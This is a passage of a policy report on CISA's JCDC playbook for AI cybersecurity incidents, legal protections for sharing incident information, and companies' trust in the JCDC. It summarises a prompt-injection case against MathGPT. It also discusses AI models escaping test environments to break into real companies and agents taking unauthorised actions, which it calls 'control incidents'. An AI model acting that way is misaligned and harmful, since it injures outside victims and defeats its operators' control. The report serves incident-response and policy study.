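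A developer can email the answers to the JCDC, or submit them through CISA's encrypted web form and then tell a JCDC representative. CISA accepts incomplete reports, which is sensible because few companies could complete all nine headings on the first day. Attack demonstrations that are not widely known should instead go to CISA's service for coordinating vulnerability disclosure, because a leaked demonstration would give attackers a head start.

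A frontier developer would still hesitate over some of the questions, because it may regard its model's architecture and training data as its most valuable secrets, and some of its competitors belong to the JCDC. The form asks only for what the company knows and is willing to share, so a cautious developer could describe the attack and leave out the architecture and training data. That would often be enough to warn others, but they might not be able to tell whether their own models have the same weakness.

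### MathGPT and PyTorch

The playbook illustrates the process with two real cases. Both also appear in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains.

MathGPT was a small website that answered maths questions. Language models of the time were bad at exact arithmetic, so the site used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn each question into a short computer program, ran the program and showed the user the result. In January 2023 a researcher found that some questions made the model write programs that the site's owners never intended to run. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The facts of the case are roughly as follows, under the form's nine headings.

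| Heading on the form | What a report on MathGPT could contain |
|---|---|
| Description | A confirmed vulnerability, which a researcher found and demonstrated |
| First detection | The researcher's own experiments, followed by a report to the site's owners |
| System vulnerabilities | The site ran code written by the model without adequate checks |
| Affected AI systems | The MathGPT website, the GPT-3 model behind it, and Streamlit, the software used to build the site |
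| Affected users or victims | The site's owners, and users who could have lost the service |
| Broader impacts | Access to the host computer's settings and to the secret key for the owners' GPT-3 account, which an attacker could have used at their expense |
| Mitigations | The teams responsible blocked certain prompts and replaced the key |
| Attribution | A researcher who disclosed the problem, with no criminal group to identify |
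| Technical data | The prompts and the model's responses, shared only with people who need them |

Such a report would be more useful to other companies whose products run model-written code than to MathGPT, which would need little help by the time anyone completed it. Those companies could check whether they had made the same mistake and learn from the entry on broader impacts why it was urgent. An ordinary vulnerability report might have described a web application that ran unsafe code without mentioning the model's role.

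PyTorch is a better example of why companies need each other's reports. Researchers and companies around the world use this free software to build AI models. In the last week of December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to a public software library under the same name as a component of PyTorch's daily test version. Some people who installed the test version on Linux computers received the attacker's package instead of the real one. The malicious package collected information from their machines, including files that could hold passwords and keys, and sent it out. PyTorch's maintainers told users to remove the package, renamed their own component and took control of the old name.

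In this case the useful entries on the form are different ones, namely the package's name, the dates and the address it sent data to, which would let any company search its own machines within minutes. The heading on broader impacts includes a question about the supply chain, and the answer here could be a list of AI laboratories. No model misbehaved, and the attack would have worked on almost any popular software. As with Log4j, the danger came from a component that many organisations had installed without much thought.

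Neither case would have put much strain on the JCDC. Both had an identifiable fault that the people responsible could fix quickly. Nobody had to disclose a trade secret or withdraw a frontier model.

### What CISA does with a report

When a report arrives, CISA first sorts it by urgency. Staff check whether it is accurate, combine it with other reports and analyse the result. They also remove details that would identify the sender and add context from other sources. In a case like PyTorch, one company might report strange traffic from a researcher's laptop, and another might report the package that caused it. Neither company would have the full story until somebody combined the reports.

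CISA can then publish a warning or send it to a smaller group, within the limits of the sender's colour label. If the problem needs more work, CISA can open dedicated channels, ask for more frequent updates and arrange for analysts from several organisations to compare findings.

The playbook calls the more intensive stage enhanced coordination. Partners may choose it when routine sharing is not enough. CISA decides its own actions based on the information it has, and may change them as the situation develops. Each company decides whether to take part and what to do on its own systems. No one can order the whole group into enhanced coordination. The fact sheet gives no threshold for it, such as a number of victims, and no deadline for a decision.

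The flexibility lets partners start early, before anyone can show that an incident is serious enough to meet a formal test, but it also lets everyone wait. In its Ukraine plan, the JCDC had agreed in advance on the phases of the crisis and the objectives for each. The fact sheet has no equivalent for AI, so participants would have to settle much of this during the incident.

Once they do begin, they can take several actions at the same time:

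- identify and notify victims;
- share information and tools for detecting the attack;
- expose the attacker's methods and disrupt the servers behind them;
- publish threat intelligence;
- offer CISA's services to organisations at risk, and reassess the threat as it changes.

These are the JCDC's usual strengths. CISA says that the list is not complete, but every item on it is directed at an attacker or a victim. The list does not include delaying a model's release, restricting who may use the model or pausing its training. The reporting form includes rolling a model back to an earlier version among the repairs a developer might describe, but the developer would make that decision alone.

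### Three tests of the definition

The playbook's working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see something, integrity means that nobody has tampered with it, and availability means that it works when people need it. The definition also covers other systems that the AI system enables or has created, and information stored on any of these systems.

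**Stolen model weights.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission. If an intruder copies them from a developer's servers, the theft clearly falls within the definition, because it breaches "confidentiality" and the intruder acts "without lawful authority". "Imminently" covers an intruder whom the developer catches before the copying begins. The form also suits this case, because it has entries for the model, how the intruder got in and the data taken. The JCDC could help trace the attacker and warn other developers that they may be targeted.

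A developer might ask a model to attack a practice network, only for a configuration error to give the model internet access and for the model to break into a real company. The company never gave permission, so the break-in meets the "without lawful authority" part of the definition. It is harder to show that the break-in affected a system the definition protects. The victim's payroll server is not an AI system, and the developer's model neither enabled nor created it. The model itself may be working exactly as it did before the break-in.

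A lawyer could argue that the test environment was part of the developer's AI system and that the escape damaged its integrity. A victim that runs its own AI products might also qualify. But these arguments depend on details that have little to do with the danger. For the victim, this is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and the JCDC could handle it as one. The AI form is less suitable because it requires an attacker's identity, techniques and tools, and here the developer would have to name its own model as the attacker.

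This case became real in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models had broken out of tests (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). That October, NIST (the federal standards agency), NSA and CISA proposed a new category, the "control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), whose title uses the government's now preferred term for advanced AI. A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits.

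The agencies distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which an AI system is the source. One event can be both, but an agent could also cause a control incident without hacking anything, by making an unauthorised payment or moving a piece of machinery. The playbook's definition would miss many of these events because it defines an incident by its target.

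**An unreleased model that proves far more capable than expected** is the case closest to a capability emergency, and almost every part of the definition excludes it. The developer has the legal right to train and test its own model, and nobody has stolen the model, altered it or put it out of action. The word "imminently" applies only to a threat against one of the listed systems. A model that has only passed a test has not yet threatened any of them, even if other people could soon be in danger.

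The October 2026 category doesn't close this gap either. If testers ask a model to look for flaws in water utilities' software and it finds dozens, it has done what they asked, so there has been no control incident. The guidance's near-miss category doesn't cover alarming results from a model that followed instructions, because a near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident.

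The developer could still usefully report the flaws. CISA accepts reports of vulnerabilities that worry a partner even when there is no sign that anyone has exploited them, and its disclosure service could pass each one to the firm that makes the software. But dozens of separate reports would leave out the most important fact, which is that a model can now find such flaws cheaply and other developers may soon have one like it. The form has no heading for this information, and none of the actions listed under enhanced coordination deals with it.

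### Why CISA left AI safety out

CISA's fact sheet places "AI safety topics, such as risks to human life, health, property, or the environment" outside the playbook's scope, along with questions of fairness and ethics. According to the fact sheet, anyone who faces a safety risk should respond promptly under their own procedures.

A narrow scope makes sense because the JCDC's analysts and incident responders know how to trace a stolen password, but few of them could assess whether a model gives dangerous help with biology. A wider scope would have required different experts, and probably different agencies, before anyone could agree on a first draft.

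It would also have made companies more cautious. A developer may be willing to give competitors the address of a server that attacked it, but it will be much less willing to tell them and several federal agencies that its own product might endanger the public. Such a report could invite lawsuits or new rules. The 2015 Information Sharing Act also protects only certain kinds of cybersecurity information, so CISA could not have promised the same protection for a general safety report.

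On the technical side, Lucas doubted that AI incidents were very different from others, and thought that existing processes in cybersecurity, healthcare and finance could adapt. On this view, a hospital should report a dangerous diagnostic model the way it reports other dangerous equipment. His argument works better for an AI application in one industry than for a general-purpose model that creates the same danger for utilities, hospitals and banks in the same week, since no single industry's process would cover all of them.

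The boundary is also difficult to apply. If an attacker tampers with an AI system that controls a chemical plant, the playbook covers the attack but not the danger to the workers. The form asks about financial harm and the effects on critical infrastructure, which are hard to separate from risks to property and health. CISA's staff would surely not ignore a threat to life reported on the wrong form, and the agency says it welcomes any information. But a developer's lawyer who read the disclaimer before approving a report could reasonably conclude that the company had no agreed way to raise a safety problem through the JCDC.

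The narrow scope was probably right for a first playbook in early 2025, because it let companies with little experience of working together agree on something they could use. But it leaves safety emergencies to "their own applicable process or procedures", which may differ from one developer to the next. When the danger comes from a new capability, the companies would first have to work out whom to tell, which is the problem the Reston exercise was supposed to solve.

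### What has happened since January 2025

CISA called the playbook a "living document" when it published it, and Easterly, then the agency's director, said CISA would update it regularly. She left office the following Monday, as the new administration arrived. Axios reported that Republican leaders in the Senate had called for abolishing the agency. Alex Levinson, Scale AI's head of security, told Axios that his company would keep sharing information with its JCDC partners even if the programme ended.

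There is no public record of a revised playbook, a third AI exercise or an incident that JCDC members handled under the playbook. In September 2025, eight months after the playbook was published, CISA's page on the exercises listed only the two from 2024 and still described the playbook as yet to be written.

Even so, the playbook may be in use. Most of the JCDC's work is private, and a developer that successfully reported an attack might have good reason not to publicize it. Companies may also have copied the checklists into their own procedures, as CISA asked them to. But AI changed a great deal in those two years, and a plan that nobody has rehearsed since 2024 is likely to have outdated contacts and assumptions about what models can do.

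CISA also wrote the October 2026 guidance with NIST and the NSA. It contains ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling control incidents, including drills and notice to affected parties and the government. But Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussion of the new task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

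## What legal protection do developers have when they share information?

A developer that wants to follow the playbook will usually ask its lawyers first. The main law that might reassure them is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies well when they report an intrusion or a software flaw. It is doubtful whether the Act covers the results of a dangerous-capability test, and it does not protect rivals that agree to delay a release. The Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it again.

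### Why a lawyer might object

Suppose an intruder has copied files from an AI developer's servers, and one of the developer's engineers wants to post the details in a JCDC channel that afternoon. The company's lawyer has reasons to hold the message back. Anyone named in the logs could sue over the disclosure. Competitors also read the channel, and lawyers worry that private exchanges between rivals could violate antitrust law, which forbids companies to conspire against competition.

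A message from a developer to a federal agency becomes a government record. A journalist or a competitor can request it under freedom of information law. Agencies can withhold trade secrets, but the developer cannot be sure in advance that they will withhold its message. A regulator might also see the message and open an investigation.

A company that shares information also risks losing legal rights it already has. In American courts, privilege lets a company withhold its lawyers' advice from opponents in a lawsuit, but the company can lose that protection by showing the advice to outsiders. If a lawyer commissioned the technical report on a break-in, sending the report to the JCDC could give future opponents a claim to read it. A trade secret can also lose its legal protection if its owner does not keep it secret.

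These worries seem to affect reports about AI in particular. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, cited experts who said that uncertainty over liability is a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

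### What the Act protects

Congress passed the 2015 Information Sharing Act after discussing with companies and others what legal framework they needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. The Act covers two kinds of material, and the definitions of both are in section 650 of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024). A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

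- malicious probing of a network;
- a security vulnerability, or a way to exploit one;
- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in;
- the means by which an attacker controls a machine from a distance;
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including what the attacker took;
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure.

A defensive measure is an action, device or technique that someone applies to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat or vulnerability. A filter that blocks a hostile prompt would qualify. The definition excludes measures that damage other people's systems without their consent, such as a program that breaks into an attacker's server and wipes it.

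Under section 1503 of the U.S. Code, a company may share either kind of material with the government or any other company, as long as it does so to protect a computer system. It must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Recipients must follow any lawful restriction the sender attaches, so a Traffic Light Protocol label may have more force on a protected indicator than it has on its own.

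The other protections depend on where the company sends the material.

| Risk | Sent to another company | Sent through Homeland Security's official channel | Emailed straight to another agency, such as the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over the sharing itself | Protected | Protected | Generally not protected |
| Antitrust claims | Protected, within limits | Rarely a concern | Rarely a concern |
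| Freedom of information requests | The law does not reach private companies' files | Exempt | Exempt |
| Use by regulators | No specific protection | Restricted | Restricted |
| Loss of privilege | No specific protection | Protected | Protected |

The official channel accepts email, web forms and automated feeds. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says companies that use it get stronger protection because it includes the shield against lawsuits. Section 1505 of the U.S. Code requires courts to promptly dismiss any case against a company for sharing or receiving protected material in line with the Act. The shield covers only the sharing, so a customer could still sue the developer for the careless security that let the intruder in.

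How the legal protection applies on Slack is less clear, because CISA, the NSA and the FBI may all read a message at once. Congress wrote the channel rule six years before the JCDC existed, and it covers "electronic mail or media" without mentioning shared chat. However, the Act makes an exception for follow-up conversations with an agency about an indicator the company has already shared, to describe the threat or develop a defence. A cautious company could therefore send its first report through the official channel and then move to Slack. This would take a few extra minutes and could help the company avoid a lawsuit.

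The restriction on regulators also has exceptions. No agency may use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action, but agencies may draw on indicators when they write rules about the security of computer systems. Officials may also use them to respond to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and to prosecute fraud, espionage or the theft of trade secrets. The Act also leaves reporting duties under other laws in place. One of these duties has not yet taken effect, because CISA's rule on mandatory incident reports missed its October 2025 deadline and has been under White House review since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times.

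Two other provisions should make companies more comfortable joining a group like the JCDC. The Act creates no duty to warn others or to act on a warning, so a water utility that reads about a flaw takes on no new legal duty under it. It also does not allow an agency to withhold indicators from a company because the company has shared none, according to section 1507 of the U.S. Code. CISA can therefore do little to enforce its "reciprocal expectation" of JCDC members.

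### Five disclosures a developer might make

The Act was written for network defenders, and the less directly a developer's information relates to an actual attack, the less well the Act fits it. The table shows how the Act's text applies to five possible disclosures.

| What the developer would disclose | Does the Act cover it? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of an intrusion | Yes | Very little |
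| A software flaw found by a model | Yes, including how to exploit it | Whether it covers details of the model that found the flaw |
| Results of a dangerous-capability evaluation | Partly, and only for cyber capabilities | Whether a model's general ability to attack computers counts as a threat |
| Evidence that AI is speeding up the lab's research | Almost certainly not | How well ordinary confidentiality law would protect it |
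| An agreement among rivals to delay a release | Almost certainly not | How a court would judge the agreement under ordinary antitrust law |

Congress meant to protect the sharing of signs of an intrusion. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer could share the address of the attacker's server, explain how the attacker got in and list the stolen files. The definition expressly includes a description of stolen information. The developer would not have to hand over the weights or explain the model's design to get this protection.

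The Act may not cover distillation attacks, in which a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Act excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. This exclusion might apply to a rival that used ordinary accounts, even if it copied abilities that were very expensive to build. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association through which companies share threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the current definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. But he also wanted Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks.

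A software flaw found by a model gets the same protection as one found by a person, because a vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. In the earlier example of the waterworks, the developer could tell CISA and the maker of the control software about every flaw and every working attack. It is harder to argue that the model's name, or the fact that it needed only an hour and a few dollars, is "necessary" to describe the flaw, even though everyone else would learn from those details how little time they have.

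Contracts could also complicate such a report. Suppose the developer tested the software under a confidentiality agreement with its maker and then warned the utilities. The developer could cite the Act's bar on lawsuits over protected sharing, but the maker could cite section 1507, which leaves existing contracts intact.

Legal protection is least certain for the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. These tests check whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example by attacking a network or explaining how to make a pathogen. If the model finds specific flaws during the test, the developer can share them as vulnerabilities. But the developer might also want to report that the model took over a practice network in seven of ten attempts, which does not identify a flaw in anyone's software.

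A lawyer who wanted to share the result could call it an attribute of a cybersecurity threat, the broadest item in the definition. Another lawyer could reply that the Act defines a threat as an "action" on or through a computer system, and that a model in a laboratory has not taken any action against anyone. The second reading looks stronger while the model stays in the lab, but the first would be much easier to defend if criminals had stolen the model or were already using it. Bureaucracy Times reported that both GAO and the Congressional Research Service had noticed the wider problem. According to GAO, threats specific to AI are difficult to report because the Act is older than generative AI.

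A test result showing that a model gives dangerous help with biology falls outside the Act because no computer system is at risk. The Act mentions weapons of mass destruction only in its list of purposes for which officials may use a cyber threat indicator, and that clause does not make a biology result an indicator.

**Evidence that AI is speeding up a lab's research** might be the earliest sign of a capability emergency. For example, a developer might find that its models have halved the time it needs to produce their successors. That finding describes no attack or vulnerability, so the developer would have to rely on ordinary law if it told the government. It could still ask the agency to withhold the report as a trade secret, but it might have to show that the information qualifies. The Act also wouldn't limit what regulators could do with the report.

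It would be even riskier for a developer to tell competitors when its next model is due or how fast its research is moving. Both are close to what section 1507 calls "information regarding future competitive planning", which the Act expressly does not permit companies to exchange. The same section does not protect sharing prices, costs or customer lists.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

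The antitrust exemption lets two or more companies exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other prevent, investigate or reduce a cybersecurity threat. Companies in the JCDC can therefore compare what they see on their networks. But the Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market or boycotts.

If three developers agreed to hold back their new models for two months, they would be agreeing not to compete for that time. A company would be taking a large risk if it relied on a provision about shared information and technical help to protect such an agreement. Its lawyers could argue that the delay is "assistance" in reducing a threat, because it would give utilities time to repair their systems, but this would stretch the meaning of the provision.

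A safety motive might not protect developers either. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. A court might be more willing to accept a short delay linked to a specific repair than a permanent ban on bidding, but developers would find out only after someone sued.

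Each developer can still decide on its own to delay its model. CISA could tell all three about the flaws in the utilities' software, and each could then wait without promising the others anything. But a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and it can't ask its rivals for assurance that they will wait too.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the 2015 Information Sharing Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. The Act then lapsed for six weeks during a government shutdown. The funding bill that reopened the government on 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse, and the Act did lapse again 11 weeks after its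 revival.

This short lapse ended on 3 February 2026, when President Trump signed a spending bill that extended the Act to 30 September. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* noted that Congress had left the Act's substance unchanged, so the definitions still made no specific provision for AI. A September stopgap bill extended the Act again, to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. In the first week of December 2026, the Act was still in force but due to expire within days.

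Information that a company shared while the Act was in force stays protected after the Act expires, under section 1510. Protection for information shared during a lapse is less certain. Bureaucracy Times, citing CISA's guidance, treats both lapses as periods without protection. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a note from the law firm Wiley, describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry. The Act's structure gives Wiley's view some support, because section 1510 sets a single period with a start date and an end date, and if Congress moves the end date, there is no gap. But a company could not have known in October 2025 that Congress would move the end date.

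Most of the government wants a longer renewal. The White House has been pushing for one since at least the spring, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026). The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He told Roll Call he would support a long-term renewal if Congress also banned officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects mainly to CISA's past work on disinformation, which has little to do with threat indicators. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed a ten-year extension with no changes, but says Paul will not let one proceed.

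Supporters are now trying to extend the law through the annual defence bill. Only the House version, which passed in July, contains a ten-year extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). In a letter on 1 November, 35 industry groups asked the House and Senate negotiators to keep the extension. They argued that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders need to share information faster, and that companies share faster when they are sure of the law.

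So far, the lapses do not seem to have stopped much sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. His account deserves some weight because his association sees a good deal of the sharing, and because he supports renewal and so has no obvious reason to play down the damage. But the association's members were already used to sharing before the Act first lapsed, and they have contracts, contacts and lawyers who have approved the practice many times.

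Many AI developers have far less experience of this, so they are more like the hesitant newcomers than like Daniel's members. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that the short renewals make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the Act in their long-term plans. CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2026) found that weaker liability protections had strained trust between companies and the government. Neither source measured how many reports companies held back, which would be hard to count because a report that a lawyer stops leaves no public trace.

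Daniel suggested renewing the Act unchanged for a few years while Congress works out what AI companies need to share. This seems sensible. Renewing the current text for ten years would end the uncertainty over when it expires, but it could also remove the pressure on Congress to address capability evaluations.

### Who may sit in the meeting

Even when the information is safe to share, a joint meeting can fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Act applies when an agency sets up or uses a group with outside members to get the group's collective advice. The group generally needs a charter and a balanced membership, and it must announce its meetings and open them to the public. Congress wanted to stop favoured companies from shaping policy in private.

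The rules on advisory committees are less likely to cover groups that only exchange facts or do operational work, so JCDC analysts can probably compare notes on an intrusion without breaking them. A group of developers that recommended whether the government should restrict a new model would look much more like an advisory committee, and it could hardly discuss an unrepaired flaw in a public meeting.

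Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt an advisory committee from the 1972 law. The department used this power for the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which it created in 2006. Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership* explains that the council let companies from each industry meet privately with the responsible agencies to discuss security risks and how to address them.

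The department ended the council in March 2025. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)* cites the termination notice of 12 March and an executive order President Trump signed the month before. Smart Cities Dive reported that the sudden decision frustrated and alarmed infrastructure operators. The JCDC did not depend on the council and continued, but companies lost the main protected setting for discussing policy with several agencies at once.

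They waited almost 16 months for a replacement. In July 2026 the department set up the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. CISA manages it and appoints the members, who come from companies, trade associations, and state and local governments. According to CyberScoop, it has four types of council:

- councils for each critical infrastructure sector;
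- cross-sector councils for emerging threats, such as newly discovered software flaws;
- councils for the infrastructure industries;
- regional councils.

A cross-sector council would be the natural place to discuss an AI model that threatens several industries at once. CyberScoop reported that ANCHOR-CI differs from its predecessor in how it exempts key meetings from transparency laws. CISA wants ANCHOR-CI to reach a wider range of partners than the old council did, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*. ExecutiveGov reported that the department authorised ANCHOR-CI for two years and that the secretary can extend it.

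ANCHOR-CI makes it easier for developers and officials to talk privately and agree on advice. But its exemption from open-meeting rules does not make an evaluation result a cyber threat indicator or allow rivals to agree to delay their products. The secrecy will also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether companies are using the meetings to protect the public or themselves.

### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

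Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows competing companies to make voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defence, and it gives them a defence against antitrust claims when they carry those agreements out. Congress has extended the meaning of national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement about AI and water utilities could plausibly qualify.

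The conditions are strict, because Congress was wary of letting competitors settle matters among themselves:

- the president, or a senior official acting for the president, must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes;
- the sponsoring agency must have rules in place for such agreements;
- an official must chair the meetings at which companies develop the agreement, with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission present;
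- the agency must normally announce these meetings at least seven days ahead and keep a full transcript, though it can close them to the public for certain reasons, such as to protect secrets;
- the Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose.

An agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it. To use section 708 as a defence in an antitrust lawsuit, a company must show that it followed the agreement and the rules. It loses the defence if it acted in order to break antitrust law. A company can also use section 708 as a defence if it broke a contract because it was carrying out the agreement in an emergency.

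An informal request from the White House would not give developers the same protection. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co. (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a formal approval procedure and the companies had not used it. Developers that jointly delayed a release at an official's request could also lack immunity.

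The government has mostly used section 708 to increase the supply of goods and services. Shipping companies have agreed to provide vessels to the military in a crisis, and they plan with officials how to use the vessels. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section to let manufacturers and distributors coordinate supplies of protective equipment, medicines and other medical goods. An agreement to keep an AI model off the market would be a new kind of use because it would limit supply, and the Attorney General might reasonably ask why each developer could not hold back its model on its own.

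Section 708 has one advantage over the 2015 Information Sharing Act, which is that developers could rely on it without worrying that it had lapsed. Congress exempted it from the expiry date that applies to most of the Defense Production Act. But agreements under Section 708 can take months to put in place. The pandemic agreement took effect on 17 August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. If a rival developer is only weeks from the same capability, the government and the companies would need to have signed their agreement before anyone trained the model.

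## How far do companies trust the Collaborative, and can it still deliver?

Besides considering the law, a company deciding whether to warn the government needs to believe that the information will not leak, that nobody will use it against the company, that something useful will come back, and that CISA has the people to act. Many members say the JCDC was valuable during Log4j and the war in Ukraine, but some contributors had given up on it by early 2024. Since January 2025, CISA has lost about a third of its staff and the JCDC has lost about 100 contractors. AI developers have also seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models.

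### Who else is reading?

The JCDC started with nine companies. By May 2024 it had 321 partner organisations, according to *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024), a review CISA requested from its panel of outside advisers, the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee. An analyst can get to know people at eight other companies, but not at 320. CISA's habit of working in groups of 20 or fewer helps, though members then have to trust CISA to choose who joins each group.

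The committee wanted CISA to set clear criteria within 60 days for who could take part in information sharing and what they had to do to remain members. It also asked for clearer rules on who could use shared workspaces, because people find it easier to trust each other when they meet in person. Easterly (2024) agreed to this in October in *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024*. She wrote that the JCDC was considering smaller communities for members with similar knowledge or roles, such as threat intelligence firms, companies working on AI and cyber insurers. CISA had not yet set the membership criteria.

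In February 2024 five security professionals who had worked with the JCDC criticised it in Politico's *Washington recruited private hackers for help. Far-right pressure is pushing them away*, but none of their published complaints was about a leak. Companies seem to worry more about what the law might force the government to release. When the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in March 2025, several industries stopped sharing sensitive material. The oil and gas industry cancelled its spring meeting with the government and withheld the work of its cyber groups, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Telecommunications companies paused research on using AI to analyse threats and froze a project with the NSA on attacks by foreign states.

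FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, said in February that companies still did not know whether the council's replacement would protect them in the same way. ExecutiveGov reported that when the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived that July, Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin called it a "game changer". ANCHOR-CI's exemption from transparency laws should ease the fear that stopped the oil and gas companies.

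CISA has also struggled to keep contributors to Automated Indicator Sharing, a separate system for exchanging cyber threat indicators automatically between computers. Participation fell from 304 organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to SC World's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*. The department's inspector general mainly blamed CISA's poor efforts to recruit and keep contributors. The number of indicators fell by 93% over the same period, largely because a single federal agency stopped sharing over security concerns. Three years later, CISA still had no final plan for the system's future, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). These figures do not measure trust in the JCDC, which relies more on conversations between people, but they show how much a sharing system can depend on one large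 contributor. The same could be true of a body with only a handful of frontier developers.

### Tips that went nowhere

The most common complaint about the JCDC is that members share more information than they receive. A senior threat analyst told Politico that CISA once took months to pass on a tip about an imminent ransomware attack, and that the attack had happened by then. The analyst would not name the victim or give dates, so Politico could not confirm the story. This is only one case, and CISA did send thousands of other ransomware warnings. But the analyst's company now bypasses CISA when it has information about ransomware, so the agency may have lost many later tips because of one delay.

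Everyone Politico interviewed also said that the JCDC had too many lawyers and policy specialists and too few people who could analyse what members posted on Slack. A former CISA official said that only a dozen of the JCDC's roughly 200 staff were technical specialists. Goldstein replied that experts from other parts of the agency regularly helped, and that a partnership often had to begin with a company's senior managers. Starting with managers is less reassuring for an analyst who needs a suspicious address checked quickly, though it is reasonable for a year-long planning project.

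Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne told Politico that the JCDC had "been dead for a while now". Goldstein said CISA had not seen participation fall significantly, and pointed to continuing work against Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. Both could be right, because a company can remain a member after its best analysts stop posting.

The advisory committee heard a much more favourable account. Its briefers consistently said that the JCDC had made the country safer, and they praised the near-immediate two-way exchange of intelligence after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ron Green of Mastercard, who led the review, said members "overwhelmingly" supported the JCDC and mostly wanted to improve it, according to CyberScoop's *Panel advises CISA on how to improve industry-government collaboration project*. The reviewers spoke to what Green called a "good subset" of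 the partners.

That is a broader sample than Politico's, but it probably leans the other way, toward the JCDC, because people who had stopped contributing had less reason to brief a CISA committee. The review team also included Langevin, who had welcomed the JCDC at its launch, and Inglis, who had praised its work on Log4j. But the two accounts agree on some of the problems. The committee recommended that the JCDC spend less time on policy and more on active or likely incidents, which is close to what the unhappy analysts wanted.

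It also proposed a "smart Rolodex", a list of each member's skills that would help CISA find the right company quickly, and exercises at least twice a year to test it. In its third year, the JCDC still needed a better way to decide whom to call. Romans, the JCDC official who had worked on the AI exercises, said that getting resources from elsewhere in CISA and from other agencies had been difficult, according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*. Easterly accepted the proposals and said in her formal reply that the JCDC had already opened new channels for urgent incidents and begun sending partners a monthly summary of its work.

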